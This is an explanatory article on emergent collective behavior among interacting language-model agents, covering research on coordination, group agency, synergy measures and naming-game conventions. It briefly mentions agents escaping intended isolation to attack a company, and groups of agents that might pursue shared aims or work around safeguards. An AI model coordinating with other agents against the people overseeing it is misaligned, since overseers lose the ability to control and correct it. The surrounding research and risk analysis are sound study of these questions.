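# Emergent collective behavior in populations of interacting language-model agents

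## Language-model agents and what it means for them to behave collectively

Emergent collective behavior in populations of language-model agents occurs when a group of interacting AI systems develops patterns that nobody instructed any member to produce. The agents may settle on a common word for something, pass an error along until all of them hold it, divide up a job, or begin to pursue an aim together. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Researchers at first studied these models one at a time, or in conversation with a human user. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of studies of how the models interact with one another. Sociologists and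 physicists have long worked on the underlying problem of how to get from the behavior of individuals to the behavior of a crowd. Individual behavior is easier to measure in language models, because a researcher can put the same situation to a single model hundreds of times and count the answers. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) bases its method on this kind of repeated sampling.

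### What an LLM agent is

On its own, a language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. It can draw only on the prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it answers and that stay fixed after training. The context window is the most text it can take in at once. The model retains nothing between calls.

An agent consists of a model and a second program around it, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a piece of software crashes. The harness writes a prompt that contains the request and a list of tools, which are actions the model can choose, such as opening a file or running a command. The model replies with text that names an action, such as opening the error log. The harness opens the log, adds its contents to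 the prompt and calls the model again. This continues until the model replies that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit. The programmer Simon Willison, who had collected 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

An agent's steps so far stay in the prompt and serve as short-term memory. For long-term memory, Willison suggests adding tools, such as one that writes notes to a file and one that reads them back. This memory is stored outside the model, where another agent may also be able to write.

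Some products chain several model calls together without any of this freedom. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which code fixes the path in advance, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. The distinction also matters for groups, because a pattern that a programmer wrote into the code is not emergent.

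An instance is one running copy of a model. Training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap, so developers spread the expense over many copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions millions. The instances share the same weights, but each has its own context, its own task and often its own owner. Running a model does not change its weights, so instances cannot use them to pass on what they read or conclude. Shared weights do give the instances the same habits, which is why much of their group behavior is hard to interpret.

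### How one agent affects another

One agent affects another when something it did appears in the other's context window. The simplest channel is a direct message, where a harness copies what one agent wrote into the next agent's prompt. Agents can also leave information for each other in a shared file, a database or a message board. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared medium *stigmergy*, a term they first used for how termites build their nests. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) sets up a minimal version, in which four agents each get what looks like a private scratch store but is in fact shared by all four.

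A market price conveys less information. It is a single number through which everyone's earlier decisions affect everyone who looks at it. Other shared resources can work in a similar way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each with a different user, that all call one online service with a cap on requests. The assistants exchange no messages, but each can use up capacity that the others need. On a public forum, an agent sees posts and counts. In the networks that Baumann and Starnini simulate, each agent learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post and then decides whether to share it too.

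Ferrarotti and colleagues write the general case as a pair of rules. Agent *i* has an internal state *h*. Its next state depends on *d*, the social information that reaches it from other agents, and on *e*, what it observes of its environment:

*hᵢ*(t+1) = *fᵢ*( *dᵢ*(t+1), *eᵢ*(t+1) )

( *d₁*(t+1), …, *dₙ*(t+1) ) = *φₜ*( *h₁*(t), …, *hₙ*(t) )

The function *f* describes the agent, and *φ* describes the channels, taking the current states of all the agents and determining what each will receive next. The same agents may form a very different group under a different *φ*. If *φ* delivers nothing, a population of *n* agents is *n* separate runs, unless the agents still affect one another through the environment *e*, for example through a price or an overloaded service. A researcher who wants to cut all contact therefore has to deal with the environment as well as the messages.

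### Laboratory populations, orchestrated teams and open communities

Evidence about groups of agents comes from three settings, which differ in who decides how the agents can affect one another.

- **Laboratory populations.** A researcher sets up the agents and the channels for the sake of an experiment. In Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten agents each propose a whole number, the numbers have to add up to a hidden target, and the group hears only "too high" or "too low".
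- **Orchestrated teams.** A designer or a lead agent lays down the roles, the order of work or the message routes. Claude Research, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes it, coordinates several instances of Claude, with some assigned to searching and another to citations.
- **Open communities.** Agents with many different owners meet on a platform that none of those owners controls, as on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

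Researchers can rerun a laboratory population with communication between the agents removed to see what effect it had, although the task is usually artificial. An orchestrated team does real work, but its designer sets the division of labor, so that division is not evidence of emergence. In such a team, only behavior the designer did not plan can be emergent, such as a mistake that each agent accepts from the one before. Nobody planned an open community as a whole, but researchers cannot rerun it, and they also have to work out which posts agents produced on their own and which came from an owner's instructions.

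Agents can also run in parallel without working together. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 Heavy runs several instances on the same task in parallel, and they depend little on each other. By contrast, when several instances of Claude Code edit the same repository, one instance's changes can conflict with another's. In August 2025, Epoch AI expected hand-written roles to give way to models trained to divide work among themselves. Where that happens, design becomes harder to distinguish from emergence, because no prompt would specify the division of labor, but a developer would have trained the models for it.

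Some cases fit none of the three settings well. One is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

### Emergent behavior and the comparison it needs

A group's behavior is emergent when no agent was instructed to produce it and testing the agents one at a time does not reveal it. Hammond and colleagues define the term similarly and distinguish it from accumulation. Their standard example of emergence is the termite colony. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it would be odd to say it has the goal of building one, but the colony builds mounds proficiently. A possible example of accumulation appears in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which mentions that crawlers, programs that download web pages for use as training data, overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them down.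 If each crawler was doing what it would have done anyway, the damage was just the sum of their separate effects.

So a claim of emergence needs a comparison, most directly with the same agents tested alone. For example, a group may come to prefer option A to an equivalent option B. If each agent already picks A when asked privately, the group only reflects a preference its members already had, but the preference came from their interaction if they show none in private.

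An agent tested "alone" can still be told what other agents are doing. Baumann and Starnini define a function *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares a post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have shared it. They measure it on single agents by describing the social situation in the prompt. They argue that such measurements can predict how far a post spreads in the full population, provided they keep both *m* and *k* rather than only the fraction, because 2 contacts out of 10 need not have the same effect as 20 out of 100. It seems the spread could still be emergent even if it can be predicted this way, since the measurements show only how each agent responds to others, and it still takes theory or simulation to work out what happens when many such responses feed into each other. But the results do mean that a test with an empty context, in which the agent is told nothing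 about others, is a weak basis for calling a group's behavior unpredictable.

The other comparison is with the same number of agents working without contact. A hundred agents make a hundred attempts, so some of a team's apparent advantage comes from trying more often. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains of multi-agent products to their heavier use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Claude Research, for example, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. A fair control keeps the number of agents, their tasks and their tools the same and removes only the contact.

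Abrahamsson and colleagues show how easily a control can remove too much. Two of their four agents each hold half of a computation, and neither can reach the answer without the other's half. One control removes the shared scratch store, which cuts the channel between the agents but also takes away a place to take notes and changes the prompt. The other control gives each agent its own store and leaves the prompt and interface unchanged, so any difference in success between this condition and the shared store is due to the sharing.

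Often nobody can run the comparison because the data have already been collected. As a statistical substitute, Riedl scrambles the data and computes the same measure of coordination again. He either mixes up which agent made which guess or shifts the agents' histories against each other in time. The time shift preserves each agent's own pattern but destroys its alignment with the others, so a score that stays the same after the shift does not depend on that alignment. Such a test can show whether the agents' behavior fits together more closely than separate histories would, but not how it came to do so.

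A result that passes these tests may still be an artifact of the set-up. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which treats groups of LLM agents as a medium for artificial-life research, requires an emergent result to persist when incidental details of the implementation change. For LLM agents, those details include the wording of a prompt and how strictly the code parses replies.

### Why a hundred copies with one answer have not coordinated

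In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 different language models to name a tree in one word, eight times each and every time in a fresh conversation. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers, even though no model had any contact with another.

If each of a hundred copies of one model, asked to name a tree, says "oak" with probability 0.95 when it has no contact with the others, about 95 of them will say it, give or take two or three. That is the baseline for judging whether contact changed their answers, and only a clear departure from it, in either direction, would suggest that it did. Someone who came across these agents on a forum might still attribute their agreement to discussion or a shared custom, because hundreds of other trees would have been valid answers.

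The baseline also has to come from the model being studied. When Parikh asks for a cheese, most models name cheddar, but Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, said "gouda" in all eight runs. A group of its copies could seem to have developed its own convention even though each copy already favored gouda before they interacted.

The same habits can produce contact by accident. In one run that Abrahamsson and colleagues trace step by step, two agents with unrelated arithmetic problems both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", so the second entry overwrote the first. One agent then read the other's number, judged it wrong and submitted its own. A program that counts how often agents read each other's entries would count this as an interaction, and in a sense it was one, but the agents did not coordinate.

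Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separate similarity from coordination by asking agents for a free choice, such as the name of a city, under three sets of rules. In the picking condition, any valid answer earns the reward. In the coordination condition, an agent earns it only by matching another agent, and in the divergence condition, only by differing. In each condition they measure the agreement rate, the probability that two independent agents give the same answer. Agreement under picking is the agents' baseline similarity. A shift from that baseline when the rules change shows the agents adjusting to each other, or at least to the idea of each other.

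The divergence condition shows that similarity can be an obstacle. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) attributes this to symmetry. Two copies with the same information and the same reasoning have nothing to break the tie between them, and if one works out a clever way to be different, the other may work out the same one. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) raises the problem for a shared resource with limited room. Suppose 100 agents compete for 50 places and each goes with probability one half. If they decide independently, attendance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If they reason alike from the same record of past attendance, their choices become correlated. With a correlation *ρ* between any two of *N* agents, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*, so even *ρ* = 0.1 raises the standard deviation above 16. Average attendance is still 50, but the overloads are much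 worse because the agents' similar choices keep them from coordinating.

Agents that have no contact with each other may still be behaving collectively. People who win a prize only if they make the same choice often succeed without communicating, by picking the option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to LLMs. An agent is coordinating if it says "oak" because it expects the others to say it, but not if it says "oak" only because it always does. Since the answer is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires a change in the incentives, as in the design of Ballestero and colleagues.

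### The bearing on arguments about catastrophic risk

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe use a unified risk model, which assumes one coherent system that has aims at odds with human interests, plans toward them and is capable enough to overcome resistance. In a distributed risk model, the danger comes from many systems interacting, and none of them need be dangerous alone. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the literature, includes networks of individually safe agents that are dangerous together. Many systems might come to act as one agent, with aims that belong to the group (group-level agency). The older argument would then apply to the group, and safety tests on a single instance could miss the problem. Or the group might cause harm without ever having an aim, because errors compound, because copies fail in the same way at the same moment, or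 because agents with different owners come into conflict. The distinction matters in practice because a group with an aim might look for a way around a safeguard, which a cascade of errors would not do. Hammond and colleagues take both possibilities seriously and observe that most safety research still deals with a single system. In February 2025, they called the discussion of group-level agency speculative and knew of no example among agents built on LLMs.

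## What makes a group an agent and how to test for it

Deciding whether a group of LLM agents has become one agent requires a definition of agency that a group could meet. The philosophers List and Pettit developed one for companies and other organizations in *Group agency* (2011). They argue that some groups really are agents, in addition to the people who compose them, and that law, morality and the social sciences have to take account of this.

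### Representations, aims and action

List and Pettit define an agent as something that represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act on its representations to pursue its aims. Pettit gives the example of a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, then adjust its movements to stand the bottle up. A machine that made the same fixed motion regardless of what was in front of it would not be an agent. The definition does not require a brain or consciousness. In a group of LLM agents, the representation might be in a shared file and the aim in a plan that members follow, provided that the group acts differently when the file or the plan changes.

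Coordination alone does not meet these conditions. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating, but they are not jointly trying to achieve anything. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), an essay on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, makes the same distinction and does not claim that the board met every criterion of corporate agency.

### The discursive dilemma

A group cannot always form its beliefs by polling its members. Suppose three agents have to decide whether a program is ready for release. It is ready only if it passes its tests (*p*) and the security review found nothing (*q*).

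| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts *p*, a majority accepts *q*, and a majority rejects their conjunction. A group that adopted all three majority views would be inconsistent, with grounds both to release the program and to hold it back. To stay rational, it has to depart from the majority on at least one of them. It could vote on *p* and *q* and derive the conclusion, but it would then release a program that two of its three members think is not ready. It could instead vote only on the conclusion, which would leave it with no view on the reasons.

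Adding a third requirement can widen the gap between the group's conclusion and its members' beliefs. Let *r* be "the documentation is complete", and suppose each agent rejects a different requirement. Each requirement still passes by two votes to one, so a group that reasons from these votes concludes that the program is ready, even though every member believes it is not.

The dilemma arises only when members disagree in particular ways. If three agents each pick at random from the four consistent positions on *p* and *q*, it arises in 6 of 64 cases (about 9 percent). Copies of one model that all give the same answers never face it, so a population of close copies could decide by majority vote for a long time without the group's view differing from its members' views.

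A programmer could also write the rule "vote on the requirements, derive the conclusion" into a harness in a few lines. The group would then hold beliefs that its members lack, but only by design. Agency is separate from emergence, since a company with founders and a charter can be an agent without being emergent. For LLM agents, the harder question is whether a group could become an agent when nobody set out to make one. An article that shares the book's title, *Group Agency*, reports that most scholars expect a group agent to have a group intention, while List and Pettit allow for a group agent without a joint intention in some circumstances. On their view, LLM agents might form a group agent without ever agreeing to do so.

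Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason at the level of the group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because a collection would seem to need to be an agent already to take that step. The puzzle may be milder for LLM agents that share a memory. One agent can notice that two conclusions in a file contradict each other and rewrite the file, and the others may simply build on the new version.

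### Whether group aims are only shorthand

One can accept the arithmetic of the dilemma and still hold that talk of a group's aims is shorthand. On this view, "the company wants to expand" means that its managers want it to expand and the staff go along. The view is attractive because the members do all the work, and no additional thing called "the group" causes anything.

List and Pettit can grant that last point, since they do not posit anything beyond the members and the way they are organized. They reply that "the group believes" is sometimes not shorthand for anything the members believe. In the case with three requirements, the group treats the program as ready and acts accordingly, but no member believes it is ready. One could replace "the group believes the program is ready" with a long description of votes and rules, but this would describe how the belief came about, not show that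 any member holds it.

Another reply appeals to prediction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) ascribes agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. The paper points out that people's behavior, too, is much easier to predict from beliefs and preferences than from neurons. If such shorthand is good enough for individuals, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be for groups.

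The dispute continues. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) sets List and Pettit's account against the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals align their intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. But researchers studying LLM agents can leave much of the dispute open, because even a sceptic about group aims should want to know whether a population will keep working toward an outcome after an obstacle appears.

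Whether a group counts as an agent also affects who is responsible for harm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organized groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their individual members, which helps when a group causes a harm that no individual can fully answer for. List extended the comparison to software in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to a published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, he holds that treating AI systems as intentional agents opens similar gaps in responsibility. He concludes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral, or if an agreement transfers liability to someone who can bear it. The reply argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and questions whether transfer agreements can fill the gaps without independent grounds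 for holding a group responsible.

List compares an AI system with a company. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's account to groups of AI agents, and suggests that highly capable agents could form fully automated corporations with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. It says such groups could be designed deliberately or emerge from markets in AI services. This is a forecast, and testing it would require a measure of how cohesive a group is.

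### Mutual information and synergy

Riedl takes his measure from information theory. The mutual information between two variables *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if *X* settles a question about *Y* that had two equally likely answers.

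Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights if the coins differ. Someone who sees only one coin still has even odds on the lamp, so each coin alone carries zero bits about it. Someone who sees both coins knows the answer, so together they carry one bit. Information of this kind, available from the parts jointly and from neither alone, is *synergy*. If instead both people copied the state of the lamp onto a card, each card would carry the full bit and the second would add nothing, which is *redundancy*. *Unique* information is what one source has and the other lacks. The total is the sum of all four parts:

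*I*(*X₁*,*X₂*;*Y*) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

There is a complication, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out. Data give three quantities: the information from *X₁*, from *X₂* and from both. The equation has four unknowns, so someone has to define one of them. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values, and synergy then comes to

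Syn = *I*(*X₁*,*X₂*;*Y*) − max[ *I*(*X₁*;*Y*), *I*(*X₂*;*Y*) ]

which is whatever the pair offers beyond its better-informed member. Riedl uses an older definition of redundancy for his main results and this one as a check.

### Riedl's guessing game

In Riedl's game, ten agents try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each agent guesses a number between 0 and 50. After each round, it learns whether the total was too high or too low, but nothing else about the others' guesses. It also does not know how many other agents there are.

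The game is hard for agents that behave identically. If the target is 127 and all ten say 12, the total is 120; if all ten then say 13, it is 130. The group can swing between the two forever. To hit 127, some agents have to respond differently to the same feedback. For example, seven could say 13 while three stay at 12.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt states the goal, lists the agent's past guesses with the feedback, and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt adds a character sketch, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who is fond of classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and also tells the agent to think about what others might guess. (Psychologists call the ability to reason about other minds "theory of mind".)

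To measure synergy, Riedl converts each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and reduces that to "high" or "low". He then asks how much two agents' current positions jointly reveal about their positions in the next round, beyond what either reveals alone. A full decomposition for ten agents is out of reach, because the number of terms explodes as sources are added, so he takes the median over all pairs. A second score concerns the whole group. With *V* as the group's error, the total minus the target, it is

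*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁)

This measure is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do, with each guess's predictive power measured separately and added up. A third measure is how much three agents, taken together, reveal about the group's next error. High values mean the agents' behavior is closely tied to what the group does next.

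| Prompt | Groups with significant pairwise synergy | Three agents predict the group's next error | Synergy beyond a naive midpoint-guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | no (*p* = 0.97) | no (*p* = 0.999) |
| Persona | 44% | no (*p* = 0.85) | no (*p* = 0.90) |
| Theory of mind | 18% | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* = 0.025) |

Riedl concludes that groups of LLM agents have the capacity for emergence and that prompts can steer them from a loose aggregate to an integrated collective. The first claim has decent support, since the shares of groups with significant pairwise results are far above the 5 percent or so expected by chance. The whole-group score gives weaker evidence. Only 3.5 percent of groups are individually significant on it, so its support for the claim depends on tests that pool all the groups.

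The comparison between prompts is more fragile. The theory-of-mind groups show the least synergy by the simple count, but they are the only groups to show any in the last column, where Riedl sorts the guesses into three levels and subtracts the behavior of a naive agent that always guesses the midpoint. If he keeps the three levels but removes only a time trend, the plain and persona groups pass and the theory-of-mind groups fail (*p* = 0.99). Riedl attributes that failure to sparse data and considers the naive agent the better baseline. He may well be right, since midpoint-guessers oscillate together without adjusting to one another, but a *p* of 0.025 in one of many variants is modest evidence.

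The prompts differ most clearly in the middle column, and this difference does not come from synergy. In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents provide no more information about the next error than the most informative two. Riedl interprets this as agents following the same group signal, which makes their behavior stable but redundant. The agents in these groups also differ most consistently from one another in how high they guess, so they seem to follow a shared signal while each keeps to its own level.

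None of this made the theory-of-mind groups significantly more successful than the others. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though the two together did (*p* = 0.014). With other models, success rates after adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas were lower in Llama 3.1 8B (14 to 5.5 percent), Gemini 2.0 Flash (75 to 71) and Qwen3 (71 to 58), and slightly higher in Llama 3.1 70B (59 to 61). Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck in loops over how the feedback fit its own guesses, so Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

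### What the synergy test leaves open

The prompts limit what the study can show about aims. They give every agent the goal of helping the group reach the number, so the common aim came from the experimenter. The theory-of-mind prompt also instructs agents to consider what roles others are playing and to adjust so as to "complement the group". The prompts don't assign specific roles, so in that sense the particular division of roles is the group's own, but the idea of dividing them came from the instructions.

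The study also does not show that a group does better than one agent, and Riedl says that was not the aim. A group almost certainly does worse on this task, because a single agent that could name the total itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent.

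More fundamentally, a system can have synergy without being an agent. The two coins and the lamp have a full bit of synergy but no representations or aims. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises among simple learning programs and in models of contagion. The test can show that a group's behavior depends on how its parts combine, as a group agent's behavior presumably would, but not that the group has beliefs or aims.

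Riedl and Rosas defend the approach against some of these worries, though Riedl co-authored the test and so is not an independent judge of it. They propose that a system's behavior counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task, and they argue that without a criterion of this kind researchers cannot properly disagree about emergence. They concede that the theory does not settle what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, over what interval, or how to define redundancy. Rival definitions try to satisfy requirements that are partly incompatible, so researchers have to choose and then check whether their result holds under other choices. Riedl and Rosas also conclude that identical parts can supply only redundant information. Copies of a model would therefore need different contexts or roles before any synergy could appear.

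*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that emergence always needs synergy. It examines a score of the same form as Riedl's whole-group score in a simulation of flocking birds. This kind of score subtracts the information each part provides separately, so information shared by ten agents is subtracted ten times. The uncorrected score is highest for flocks with an intermediate degree of order, whereas the fully corrected score is highest for flocks that move rigidly together, and some patterns count as emergent because of their redundancy. If that is right, the theory-of-mind groups, whose members align with one signal, may be more of a collective than the uncorrected score suggests. However, the simulation contains no language models, and LLM agents may not behave like its uniform birds.

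### Testing for an aim

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a group has aims. They start from a detailed model in which every member makes its own decisions, and look for a simpler model in which the group is one decision-maker with a single set of preferences. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for instance by changing what the members want. The test excludes models in which the group is indifferent between all outcomes, because anything fits that description.

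They try this on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They change the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and compute the new votes. Then they check whether a model of five countries, each with one national preference, predicts the new pollution levels better than assuming that nothing changes. The same citizens may or may not amount to an agent, depending on the voting rule. The country model cuts the error by 95 percent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect their votes have on others, and by 89 percent under a rule that adopts the median vote. When the rule picks one citizen at random to decide, the country model does 9 percent worse than assuming no change.

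Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on how the two models correspond, a group can be an agent only in the trivial sense if each member follows a fixed strategy regardless of what the others do. A hundred copies that always say "oak", whatever the others say, would be such a group.

The voting example is a proof of concept, designed to be simple rather than realistic. Applying the test to LLM agents would require intervening on a population many times and recording how it responds. This is feasible in a laboratory but usually impossible on a public platform or after an incident.

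### Five observable signs

Evidence from real deployments usually consists of messages, files and actions, and neither test works on those without much more data. One could look for the five signs below in such records. The signs are an interpretation of the theory, and neither List and Pettit, Riedl, nor Jørgensen and colleagues give this list.

1. *An aim held in common that no one assigned to the group.* An agent must have aims, and an emergent group agent must have one that did not come from a user, a designer or a lead agent. The best evidence would be that members change their methods when something blocks them and still head for the same outcome, like the robot with its bottles. If each copy pursues the outcome when it runs alone, the aim came from training or from the prompt.

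2. *Division of labor.* A group that acts on its aim has to get different parts of the work done, and identical behavior often defeats the purpose, as in the guessing game. Stable differences between agents are not enough, because random variation or a persona can produce them. It is more telling if an agent takes up a task because another has left it undone.

3. *Correction of members who deviate.* The discursive dilemma implies that a group with consistent views must sometimes act against the opinions of its members, so something has to hold them to the group's line. In a log this might appear as one agent objecting that another has broken an agreed rule, and the other complying. Language models also correct mistakes in almost any text they read, so the correction should refer to what the group has settled and not just to what is true.

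4. *Persistence when members leave.* If the aim belongs to the group, it should survive the replacement of the agents that first held it. An LLM agent's context ends when its run does, so the aim would have to live on in shared files or messages. The test is weak if every newcomer receives the same prompt as its predecessor, and much stronger if newcomers start with unrelated instructions and pick up the aim from what they find.

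5. *Results that the same agents working alone do not reach.* Any claim of emergence already needs this comparison. As evidence of agency, such results are the weakest of the five signs, because two agents that each hold half of an answer can get them by exchanging halves.

No single sign is conclusive. An orchestrated team can show all but the first because somebody built it to, so the first matters most for the claim that separate systems have formed an agent of their own. Riedl's groups show the second sign to some degree. They lack the first because the prompt supplied the aim, and they could not show the third because no agent could see what another had done. Riedl did not replace any members during a game or compare the groups with agents working alone.

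## Laboratory experiments on shared conventions

The naming game is a standard model of how people come to agree on a word. Its players have a goal only for their current pair, whereas every agent's prompt in Riedl's guessing game contained the group's goal. The naming game is therefore a cleaner test of emergence, because if a whole population ends up using one word, no agent was instructed to bring that about. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with LLM agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). They report that the agents form conventions, that a population can favor one convention even when its members start out neutral, and that a committed minority can overturn a convention.

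### How the game works

A population consists of 24 agents that all run on the same model. At each step, a program draws two of them at random and shows each a list of ten letters, reshuffled each time. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's memory starts empty and stores its own choice, its partner's choice, the payoff and the running score from its last five rounds.

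The prompt describes a different situation, a 100-round partnership game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" in which the model has to choose the letter that will earn Player 1 the most points. It does not mention a population, or that Player 2 is usually a different agent each round. Five rounds with five partners therefore look like five rounds with one erratic partner.

In these experiments, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had all settled on a single letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 70B took longer. With 24 agents, fifteen rounds are 360 pairings, or about 30 per agent. There are 276 possible pairs, so any two agents had met only 1.3 times on average. Because few pairs had met often, the winning letter must have spread from partner to partner.

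Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried larger games with Llama 3. A population of 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on a small group. Agents choosing from all 26 letters also reached consensus, but this result is less informative because they settled on "A", which Llama 3 overwhelmingly picks when it has no memory. The agents hardly needed to interact to agree. The ten-letter pool avoids this problem by leaving out "A".

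### Collective bias

In every model, some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although equivalent letters should win about equally often. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, this was partly because individual agents already favored certain letters on their first move. Individual Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference, but their populations still favored some letters. To find the source of this *collective bias*, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M.

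| Model | Agents that pick M with an empty memory | Runs that end on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

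None of the four models has a significant preference on the first move, but for three of them M becomes the convention in all or nearly all of the runs. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Its split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

The paper examines Llama 3.1's first three moves. On the first, the model picks Q with probability 0.492 and M with 0.508, a difference that could easily be chance. After one round, an agent that matched its partner keeps its letter 99 percent of the time, and one that didn't switches to its partner's letter 97 percent of the time. Averaged over the possible histories, the choice between Q and M is still even.

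The asymmetry appears on the third move, when agents are more likely to switch to the letter their partner just played if that letter is M. Suppose two agents each fail to match their partner in the first round, switch letters, and then fail to match each other in the second. One has played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M. It next picks M with probability 0.848. The other has the same history with the letters swapped, but it picks Q with probability only 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters alike.

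Play amplifies the difference, by an amount that can be calculated from these figures. Exactly one of the two agents played M when they met, but the expected number of M's on their next moves is 0.848 + 0.549, or about 1.4. For two agents that each had one success before clashing, the number rises less, from 1 to about 1.1. On average, each such meeting puts more M's into other agents' memories, which makes M slightly more likely to match and so to persist, and after enough meetings it is the only letter left.

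Does this bias belong to the group or to its members? A single agent with an empty memory does not show it, but a single agent with the right invented history does. The group contributes the histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up from the same research group, took advantage of this. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in only 1,365 different memory states. They recorded each model's choice probabilities in all of these states and then simulated populations from the stored numbers, a shortcut that agreed closely with games between live models. For very large populations, one equation replaces the simulation:

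d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*)

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents in memory state *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The equation requires only measurements on single agents, so collective bias is predictable in Baumann and Starnini's sense, provided the measurements cover the histories that arise during play. Measuring only shorter histories can mislead. For example, Llama 3.1's choices after one round lean very slightly toward Q, but the population settles on M.

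The follow-up used eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "straight" and "gay", with GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight", for example, but populations of six or more favored "gay". The word that populations converged on also depended on the model. QwQ and Phi-4 populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost alike.

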